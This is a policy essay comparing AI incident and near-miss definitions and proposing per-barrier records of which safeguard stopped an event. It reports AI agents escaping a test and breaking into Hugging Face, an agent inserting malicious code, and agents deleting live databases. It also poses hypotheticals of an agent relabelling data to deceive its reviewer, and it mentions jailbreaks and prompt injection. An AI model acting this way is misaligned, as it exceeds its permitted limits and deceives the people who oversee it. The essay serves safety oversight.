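The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed definitions in 2024 for governments to share. *Name it to tame it*, an article on its AI policy website, explains them. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an AI hazard.

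None of the four cases is an incident, because none caused harm. All four could be hazards, which Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes as cases that could plausibly lead to harm. But as with the tests for luck, what is plausible depends on what the analyst holds fixed. If the analyst holds fixed the classifier's block and the database's new location, the answer that a safeguard blocked and the deletion that removed nothing by coincidence could both go unrecorded.

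Before the OECD wrote its definitions, its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023) compared the terms that different industries use. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD found wide variation among laws and databases on whether near misses count as incidents and whether an incident requires actual harm. The OECD's later definitions separate actual from potential harm, which puts near misses among the hazards. They grade harm by type, severity, scale and reversibility, none of which describes a safeguard.

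The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards relies on public reports, mostly from the news, so it would almost never include a case where a reviewer inside a company refused a command.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported AI failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes it as voluntary and crowdsourced, with most of its top contributors coming from civil society. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a classification for the database's entries. One field, "Harm nearly missed?", records whether the incident caused harm or was a near miss.

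The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 41 incidents that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 that were unclear or unknown. Two annotators classify each incident independently, so the large number of unclear or unknown cases is probably due more to thin public accounts than to careless reading.

The database also rates severity by what happened or nearly happened. "Severe", for example, covers incidents in which a few people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. But unlike the airlines' scoring method, the CSET classification does not record what barriers remained. It would classify a near collision prevented by an automatic brake the same way as one prevented by a gust of wind.

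Two other fields come close to describing barriers. The "level of autonomy" is medium if a human oversees the system's actions. The refused command and the deletion that hit nothing would both be medium. That rating shows that each case had a reviewer, but not that one reviewer objected and the other approved. A field for causes includes "assurance", meaning that people could not adequately monitor or control the system. An annotator could use it for a safeguard that failed, but there is no equivalent for one that worked.

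### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Its central term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

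A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set to define its task or keep it under human oversight. The actions count even if they affect no one outside the organisation. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A control near-miss is an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

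The two weapon cases fall outside both definitions. A chatbot answering a question is hardly an agent carrying out actions, and a user who wants a weapon is an adversary who got exactly what they asked for.

How the two database cases are classified depends on whether the reviewer's approval counts as an instruction. The company told the agent to clear old files, and deleting a live database goes beyond that task. If the approval counts, the deletion that destroyed nothing was not a control incident. The refused command was then probably not a near miss either, because it could have run only with an approval, which would have made it an instructed action. If the approval doesn't count, the deletion was a control incident even though it destroyed nothing, and the refused command was a near miss.

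The second reading seems better. The main question in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and a careless approval doesn't change what the agent was asked to do.

The exclusion of adversaries makes it harder to judge how good a reviewer is. Suppose the agent had proposed the same deletion because of instructions hidden in a web page. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so this would be neither a control incident nor a near miss. But the reviewer would have faced the same command and had the same chance of missing it. A count of control near misses therefore leaves out some of the dangerous commands a reviewer has to catch, even if the operator logs every near miss that qualifies.

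The practices call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations are also asked to share information on incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. Hoefer expects such reports to show, over time, which safeguards catch which failures, but that would require each report to name the safeguard, if any, that stopped the event. A root-cause analysis usually explains why something went wrong, but it may not explain why the event went no further.

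Comparing organisations will also be difficult, because each sets its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work.

Other parts of the US government may cover the weapon cases. Hoefer reports that a White House task force is designing a process for developers to report incidents, and that it is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. NIST is also considering guidance on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk.

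### Three American state laws

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent that escapes its limits. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, allow 72 hours and use essentially the same definition of an incident.

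That definition is narrow. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53 even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, qualifies only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The law's thresholds for the largest harms are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fischer and Presta say that none of the escapes so far has clearly met the definition.

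All four cases fall far short of it. The deletion would probably not have been reportable even if it had destroyed the database, because few companies would lose a billion dollars that way.

Gomez and colleagues found one trigger in SB 53 that does not require confirmed harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. Suppose the agent had relabelled the live database "old" so that the reviewer would approve its deletion. If the reviewer worked for the model's developer, this might be reportable whether or not the reviewer was fooled, but it probably would not be if the reviewer worked for a customer, because the deception would not be against the developer.

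The duty to report also falls on the developer, who may know little about the event. In both database cases, the company using the agent holds the record of the reviewer's decision. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should collect reports from the whole supply chain, partly because developers often cannot observe what happens to models whose weights are public. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

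### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's list of harms is similar to the OECD's and covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property.

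Gomez and colleagues conclude that all four categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Someone can infringe an obligation protecting those rights before anyone is harmed, so if an agent copied customers' private records without authority, the copying might be reportable even if nobody ever read the records. None of the four invented cases involves such an infringement, so the Act would not require a report of any of them.

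The partial exception has little effect on near-miss reporting in general. Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework required companies to report near misses as of April 2026.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The intrusion caused some harm because the agents reached the company's production systems, but the damage was limited. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the agents' roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. The incident is the first large test of how the EU applies a definition based on harm.

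OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, and Anthropic did the same with three intrusions by its own models, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

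In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had found the companies' disclosures insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, specifically about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

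Fischer and Presta and some news reports describe this as an investigation, but Virkkunen distinguished requests for information from an investigation that could follow. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq. Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had not found any breach of the Act.

It is still unclear whether the Act covers a model in testing. Some legal experts say it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, two identical sandbox failures could have different legal consequences if only one of the escaped agents happened to reach a system that mattered in Europe.

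The other question is whether the intrusion was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta say that the definition arguably excludes it, because nobody died or was injured and it caused no serious property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or infringement of fundamental rights. Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be.

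The November questions covered how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU and which models were involved. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices. None of the published questions was about what kept each incident from getting worse. The AI Office could therefore receive complete answers and still not know whether a monitoring system ended an intrusion or the agents ran out of time.

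### Two research proposals

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, to find design choices that might suit AI. One of their seven dimensions is the "level of risk materialization", which has four values. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a chatbot classifier that performs badly in some languages. A situation arises when that condition meets the outside world, such as when speakers of those languages start using the chatbot. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm.

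Their sequence could help a regulator decide how early to ask for reports. But this scale's third value, near miss, covers every event that ended without harm, so it includes all four cases.

Wei and Heim also observe that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to report. This could skew which near misses get reported. A developer worried about penalties would have little reason to hide the blocked answer, which shows its classifier working, but a strong reason not to report the unused answer.

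Gomez and colleagues propose eight questions that sort incidents into three outcomes. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" that other countries should hear about it, and "discard" that it needs no international response. The last question is whether a near miss revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. Certain events, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, are escalated immediately at an earlier question, regardless of how much harm followed.

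Under the framework, the unused answer about such a weapon would be escalated immediately, because the chatbot gave a user the instructions. The blocked answer gave the user nothing, so it would lead to an alert at most, for instance if the request had bypassed the model's training in a way that would work on other models. Both database cases would lead to an alert if the agent's mistake could recur elsewhere, and would otherwise be discarded.

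When Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One alert came through the near-miss gate, after security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens. The actual harm was low, although criminals with the same access could have done much more. No safeguard stopped the researchers, but the framework did not need to establish that to raise the alert.

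The framework also discarded an incident in which OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. It was excluded because the AI was not part of the chain of causes. This is consistent with the framework's purpose, but someone assessing AI companies' safeguards would want the event on record, because a detector allegedly worked and the response to it failed. Ten incidents can't represent every risk, and other assessors might judge them differently, as the paper acknowledges.

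### The definitions against the four cases

The table is based on the assumptions that the person applying each definition knows the facts, that the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and that a reviewer's approval does not count as an instruction to the agent.

| Definition | Blocked answer | Refused command | Unused answer | Deletion that hit nothing | Shows what prevented the harm? |
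|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No | No | No | No | No |
| OECD hazard | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| AI Incident Database, "Harm nearly missed?" | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss, or unknown | Near miss | No |
| US control incident | No | No | No | Yes | Only that a limit was crossed |
| US control near-miss | No | Yes | No | No | Only that the limit was not crossed |
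| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU serious incident | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wei and Heim's near miss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Alert at most | Alert at most | Escalate | Alert at most | No |

Definitions that require actual harm leave out all four cases, and broad definitions of potential harm or near misses can include all four under one label. The American agencies' definitions put the refused command and the deletion that hit nothing in different categories, but they divide events by whether the agent crossed a limit. Either a safeguard or luck can stop an event before or after the agent crosses that limit.

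If an agent finds an administrator's password and writes a plan to use it, but the server crashes before it can log in, the event is a control near-miss, like the refused command, although no safeguard acted. The agent that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests had already gone far beyond its task, so that event is a control incident, like the deletion that hit nothing, although a careful maintainer refused the code. An organisation that counted every near-miss as a catch by a safeguard and every incident as a lucky escape would misclassify both of these events.

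Laws can reasonably leave out most events that end without harm. If a chatbot handled 100 million requests a day and its classifier blocked 0.05 percent of them, a duty to report every block would produce 50,000 reports a day, many of them false positives. But this argument applies mainly to blocked answers. Known safeguard failures, such as an approved deletion of a live database, should be much rarer, and the harm-based laws exclude them too.

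## Whether the two kinds of event should be recorded separately

A company whose definition includes all four cases still has to decide how to record them. It can keep separate records of events that a safeguard caught and events that went uncaught but did no harm, or put both in one category such as "near miss". The choice affects which safeguards people trust and which events they investigate.

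### The argument for separate records

1. People keep records of harmless events so that readers can revise what they believe about each barrier.
2. A caught event is evidence that a barrier works, while an uncaught harmless event is evidence against every barrier it passed.
3. Readers who can't tell the two kinds apart don't know which way to revise.
4. A record that merges them therefore fails at its purpose.

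Suppose a log lists ten near misses in which a dangerous command reached the same reviewer. If the reviewer rejected all ten, the Jeffreys formula puts the reviewer's failure rate at 4.5 percent. If the reviewer approved all ten and luck prevented the harm each time, the estimate is 95.5 percent. A log that calls them all near misses fits both. (Either estimate also assumes that the company finds missed commands as reliably as rejected ones.)

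The premise about purpose is the most open to dispute. A record can also help a company estimate how often danger arises, and the merged log is adequate for that. Ten dangerous commands count as ten whatever the reviewer did, and the team responsible for the agent may need to know little else. The argument also doesn't require separate records. Readers need some way to tell the events apart, which a field in a single log could provide.

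### Uncertainty, incentives and volume

One objection to recording them separately is that nobody may know why an event ended without harm. Andrew Hopkins discusses the six vapour clouds at Texas City in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010). On four occasions the refinery called firefighters, who sometimes sprayed the cloud with fog to make ignition less likely. No cloud exploded, but the fog may have made no difference if nothing nearby could have ignited the vapour. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue more generally that we cannot prove that precautions prevented an accident.

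This uncertainty is mostly about why no harm followed, as investigators often have better evidence of what each barrier did. At Texas City, the vent system let vapour collect near the ground all six times, whether or not the fog helped. Investigators can therefore record the vent system's failure with confidence and list the reason no harm followed as unknown.

Another objection is that companies benefit from recording that a safeguard worked. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules. According to Wei and Heim, companies then failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1 percent. If a law exempted events stopped by a safeguard from reporting, companies would have a similar reason to credit a safeguard when they had only been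 lucky.

A single category would remove any incentive to misclassify events, but readers could no longer tell safeguards from luck, and a company could still leave events out. It seems better to keep both categories, require evidence for each claimed catch, such as the reviewer's rejection in the log, and attach no reward to the classification. Hopkins reports that performance agreements for BP's senior managers measured safety by workforce injuries, which drew attention away from gas releases. A bonus for a high share of caught events could be worse, because managers could raise the share by relabelling events.

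The last objection is that there would be too many events to review. If a chatbot's classifier blocks 50,000 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs more than a thousand full-time staff for the task. In Risk & Regulation, Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in using death rates to find dangerous doctors. A simulation suggested that detecting a murderer might take 30 excess deaths and that the system could raise many false alarms. Someone would probably have to investigate each alarm, which can be shattering for an innocent doctor and takes staff away from other work.

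That is a good reason not to investigate every block, but it is also a reason to record the two kinds separately. Nearly all the volume comes from blocks, which a computer can count. If the company records its few known misses together with the blocks, the misses become harder to find.

### The argument for one category

A caught event is still a failure of whatever should have stopped it earlier. In the blocked answer, the chatbot wrote usable weapon instructions before the classifier acted. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2015) examines organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. It argues that their staff treat a near miss as a failure that reveals danger rather than as proof that they can avoid disaster. Staff who see a catch as a success have less reason to find and fix the weakness that let the danger get so far.

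People can also become used to rescuing a bad situation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Lessons from Kunduz* discusses the 2015 American air strike that hit a hospital in Afghanistan. It argues that other crews had probably taken off in haste, lost equipment or received ambiguous coordinates before, and had regained control each time. This would have encouraged a "here-we-go-again" attitude, in which people contained each problem but did not prevent the next. The article infers these earlier events and gives no count of them, but the pattern resembles that of the hospital staff who saw no need to follow up an error caught in time.

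Separate categories can also put equally dangerous events in different groups. For example, the distracted reviewer's catch and the deletion that hit nothing have the same airline score. A company that investigates only uncaught events would miss the reviewer's catch, although the reviewer is equally unreliable in both cases.

Carl Macrae, also writing in Risk & Regulation, gives a reason to place all such events on one scale. He argues that in industries with mature safety management, the "space" between a near miss and an accident consists mostly of working controls. A plane may land with slightly more than its emergency fuel reserve and be in no immediate danger, but the airline still worries that its planning, weather monitoring and communication did not protect the margin. For each event, the UK's air traffic service assesses both how much distance between aircraft was lost and how much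 control the organisation lost. Its risk managers often worry about events in which aircraft stayed the required distance apart but the crew and controllers did not seem fully aware of the situation.

These arguments show that a catch can be alarming, but they don't justify a single category. We can tell that the distracted reviewer's catch was mostly luck only because we know the reviewer rejects one dangerous command in twenty. Nobody could learn that rate from a log in which the one catch and the nineteen misses had the same name. Weick and Sutcliffe's advice is about what to conclude from a catch, and it is easier to follow if the record also lists the barriers that failed before the catch.

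### Learning from what goes right

Hollnagel and his co-authors want organisations to study successes as well as failures. They call the approach that defines safety as few things going wrong "Safety-I", and the one that aims for as many things as possible to go right "Safety-II". If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, an organisation that studies only the failure ignores 9,999 successes. They argue that successes and failures come from the same everyday work, in which people adjust what they do to changing conditions. An investigator who doesn't know how the work normally succeeds will therefore struggle to explain why it failed.

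Suppose a reviewer catches live databases because they always check when a database was last used before approving its deletion, although the company's procedure doesn't require this. If managers study only the deletions that got through, they may never learn about the extra check. They might then tell reviewers to work faster, and the reviewer would drop the check, weakening the safeguard although the procedure had not changed. A record that treats every catch as one more failure would be a poor guide to what the company needs to protect.

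The safety engineer Nancy Leveson rejects this account of existing practice. In *Safety III* (2020), she writes that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later paper with the same main title, *Safety III* (2026), contrasts the systems engineering approach with both Safety-II and the theory of high-reliability organisations, the field in which Weick and Sutcliffe work. Refineries that log every successful trip already study safeguards that worked, which is some evidence for Leveson's complaint.

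Even if Hollnagel and his co-authors are unfair to safety engineers, their advice to study successful work seems sound. They present the two approaches as complementary and recommend remaining alert to failure, so they disagree with Weick and Sutcliffe less than the labels suggest. A company can treat a catch as a warning about the earlier barriers and also ask the reviewer how they noticed the danger. Under Safety-II, the company would also observe reviewers on ordinary days, when nothing dangerous arrives, and a record of near misses cannot replace those observations.

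### A record for each barrier

A company can avoid choosing between the two filing systems by giving the event no single label. It lists the barriers relevant to that kind of event and marks each one:

- **Stopped the event:** the barrier responded to the danger, and the event went no further.
- **Failed:** the event reached the barrier and got past it. This includes a barrier that should have been on but that someone had disabled.
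- **Not tested:** the barrier was in place, but the event never reached it.
- **Absent:** the company had no such barrier, or had deliberately chosen to run without it.

The record also includes anything else that prevented harm, how severe the harm could have been, who made these judgements and how sure they were. The European Commission's aviation scheme is similar, but it gives credit to barriers that analysts only assume would have worked, whereas a barrier recorded as "not tested" gets no credit.

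The weapon cases would look like this:

| | The blocked answer | The unused answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | Failed | Failed |
| Classifier | Stopped the event | Failed |
| Check on the user's account | Not tested | Failed |
| Anything else that prevented harm | Nothing known | The user never acted on it |
| Potential severity | Many deaths | Many deaths |
| Who decided | An analyst who read the reply | An auditor who found the reply in a random sample |
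| How sure | Sure about the classifier; unsure whether an attack would have followed | Sure about the failures; a real developer would be unsure about the user |

And the database cases like this:

| | The refused command | The deletion that hit nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the agent's permissions | Absent | Absent |
| Reviewer | Stopped the event | Failed |
| Copy of the data | Not tested | Not tested |
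| Anything else that prevented harm | Nothing known | An engineer had moved the database |
| Potential severity | Loss of a live database | Loss of a live database |
| Who decided | A database engineer from another team | The same engineer |
| How sure | Sure | Sure, because the colleague who moved the database explained why |

Readers can sort these entries into the three classes or count them all for a single total. To estimate a barrier's failure rate, they use only the entries where the barrier failed or stopped the event.

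The entries also include information that neither filing system would collect. In both database cases the same barrier was missing, because the agent's account had permission to delete a live database. The company could remove that permission without deciding whether its reviewer is effective.

This format also discourages overclaiming. A company that wants credit for its classifier has to record that its chatbot first failed to refuse. If it exaggerates the number of catches, it also exaggerates how often its chatbot writes dangerous answers.

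Separate recording can also reveal a barrier that worked until someone overruled it. In an article in Risk & Regulation, Ulku Oktem and colleagues cite a US Food and Drug Administration report on the Peanut Corporation of America. The company repeatedly shipped peanut butter that had tested positive for salmonella and then passed a second test. Because nothing bad happened at first, it came to see such batches as risk-free and did not change its manufacturing conditions. An outbreak later killed several people. A log with one result per batch would list these batches as "passed", whereas separate entries for the two tests would have shown the repeated positive results.

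Hollnagel and his co-authors would object to the marks themselves. They accept that a machine part either works or fails, but consider it meaningless to describe people and organisations this way, because their performance always varies. This is a fair objection to calling a reviewer "working" or "failed", but a much weaker one to marking a single decision, since the reviewer either rejected the command or didn't. The entry should also record the conditions of that decision, such as how many commands the reviewer had already seen that day and what they looked at, because otherwise a careful catch and a lucky one will have identical marks.

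The term "absent" also needs a limit, because investigators can always think of another barrier that might have helped. A company should agree on its list of barriers beforehand and change it only between reporting periods.

A safeguard's failure rate depends on how the company counts entries it is unsure about. Suppose a classifier has 50 entries marked "stopped" and 8 marked "failed". Analysts are sure that 30 of the 50 were real dangers and only 60 percent sure of each of the other 20. The expected number of real catches is 42, which gives 8 failures in 50 real dangers, or 16 percent. If all 20 doubtful cases were real, the rate would be 14 percent, and if none were, 21 percent. Publishing this range is more honest than picking the count that looks best.

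### Individual reports and counts

Even this short record is too much work for every blocked answer. For most catches, software can fill in the marks and add them to a count. An event deserves an individual report, with a person reading the evidence, if the potential harm was serious and at least one of these is true:

- it passed every barrier meant to stop it;
- a barrier stopped it with nothing dependable behind;
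- the barrier that stopped it usually misses such dangers;
- the company has not seen this kind of danger before.

By these rules, the unused answer and the deletion that hit nothing deserve reports. So does the refused command, because the copy behind the reviewer works only one time in ten. The blocked answer would usually just be counted, provided the company has tested the check on the user's account and found it dependable. If that check misses half the time, as in the airline scoring example, the blocked answer needs a report too, at least until the company improves the check. If the company doesn't improve it, there could be thousands of reports about the same weakness.

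Severity alone would be a bad way to choose which events to study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm, so a hospital that read only the worst reports would ignore most of its evidence. Hollnagel and his co-authors recommend choosing events by frequency, because small, frequent events are easier to understand and manage. For dangerous AI systems this can't be the only rule, since a rare failure may have causes that the frequent ones don't share. An unexpected rise in the number of any type of event should also trigger a report, even if each event was minor.

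Counts are reliable only if someone checks a sample. Suppose analysts read 200 of each day's 50,000 blocks, which takes about four people at ten minutes per block. If 20 of the 200 are real dangers, the classifier stopped about 5,000 real dangers that day, although the sample is compatible with anything from about 3,300 to 7,500. The other 45,000 or so blocks were false positives.

The company should also date its rules for individual reports. Macrae observes that after an accident, organisations tend to widen what they treat as a near miss. They may then receive more reports because they are looking at more events, and mistake the increase for growing danger.

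### Who should check the marks

The people who run a barrier usually know most about what it did, so they should write the first version of the record. They also have the most to gain from writing "stopped the event", so someone else should confirm it. European aviation law divides the work this way. Its article *Quality and content of occurrence reports* requires an authority to endorse each report's risk classification.

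The checker needs enough authority to change a mark that a manager likes. Hopkins describes a process safety manager at Texas City who understood the importance of close calls and had co-written an article on an earlier BP accident, but who did not report to the site manager and had little influence. BP's senior safety experts in London had no authority over the site either. Investigators of the Columbia accident recommended that NASA create a technical authority that could overrule managers and veto a launch. An AI company could have its checkers report to someone outside the product team, such as a board committee.

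A second person should mark a random sample of entries without seeing the first person's answers. If the two disagree in one case out of five about whether a reviewer or an engineer stopped the event, small changes in the totals mean little. A company that uses an AI model to assign marks should also compare the model's marks with people's, especially if the model and the classifier come from the same developer and may share blind spots.

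### Internal logs, shared databases and regulators

The same marks can serve all three kinds of record, but each kind needs a different amount of detail. A developer's internal log should contain everything, including the exact wording of a request that got past the classifier, because engineers need it to make repairs.

A shared database is mainly useful for failures that could happen to other developers. It can list the barriers and their marks without naming the company, and should usually leave out wording that others could copy. It shouldn't rank companies by their number of catches, which depends on how many dangerous requests they receive and how broadly they block. Wei and Heim attribute the success of NASA's aviation reporting system partly to removing identities and protecting reporters from most penalties. They report that only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined a similar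 system. AI developers may be equally reluctant, since they compete closely and already hesitate to share technical details.

A regulator needs reports on fewer events, with firmer evidence. It should require an individual report when an event with serious potential harm gets past every barrier, even if nobody is hurt. It could also require one when such an event gets past a barrier that the developer's safety case relies on, because the next event might get past the others too. For ordinary catches, periodic counts with sampling results should be enough.

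The duty to report should depend on the failed barrier and the potential harm, which a regulator can check, not on the company's opinion of what prevented the harm. Otherwise companies could avoid reporting by claiming that a safeguard stopped the harm, the same kind of loophole as the encryption exemption. Vague thresholds create similar problems. Wei and Heim describe car makers who responded to unclear federal requirements by denying that defects existed or were related to safety. In one case, the company later recalled cars for the same defect.

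In the first few days, a company may not know what stopped an event. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents a company could send a short initial report and add the results of its investigation later. The initial report could mark only the barriers known to have failed, and the company would add the other marks when it had evidence for them.
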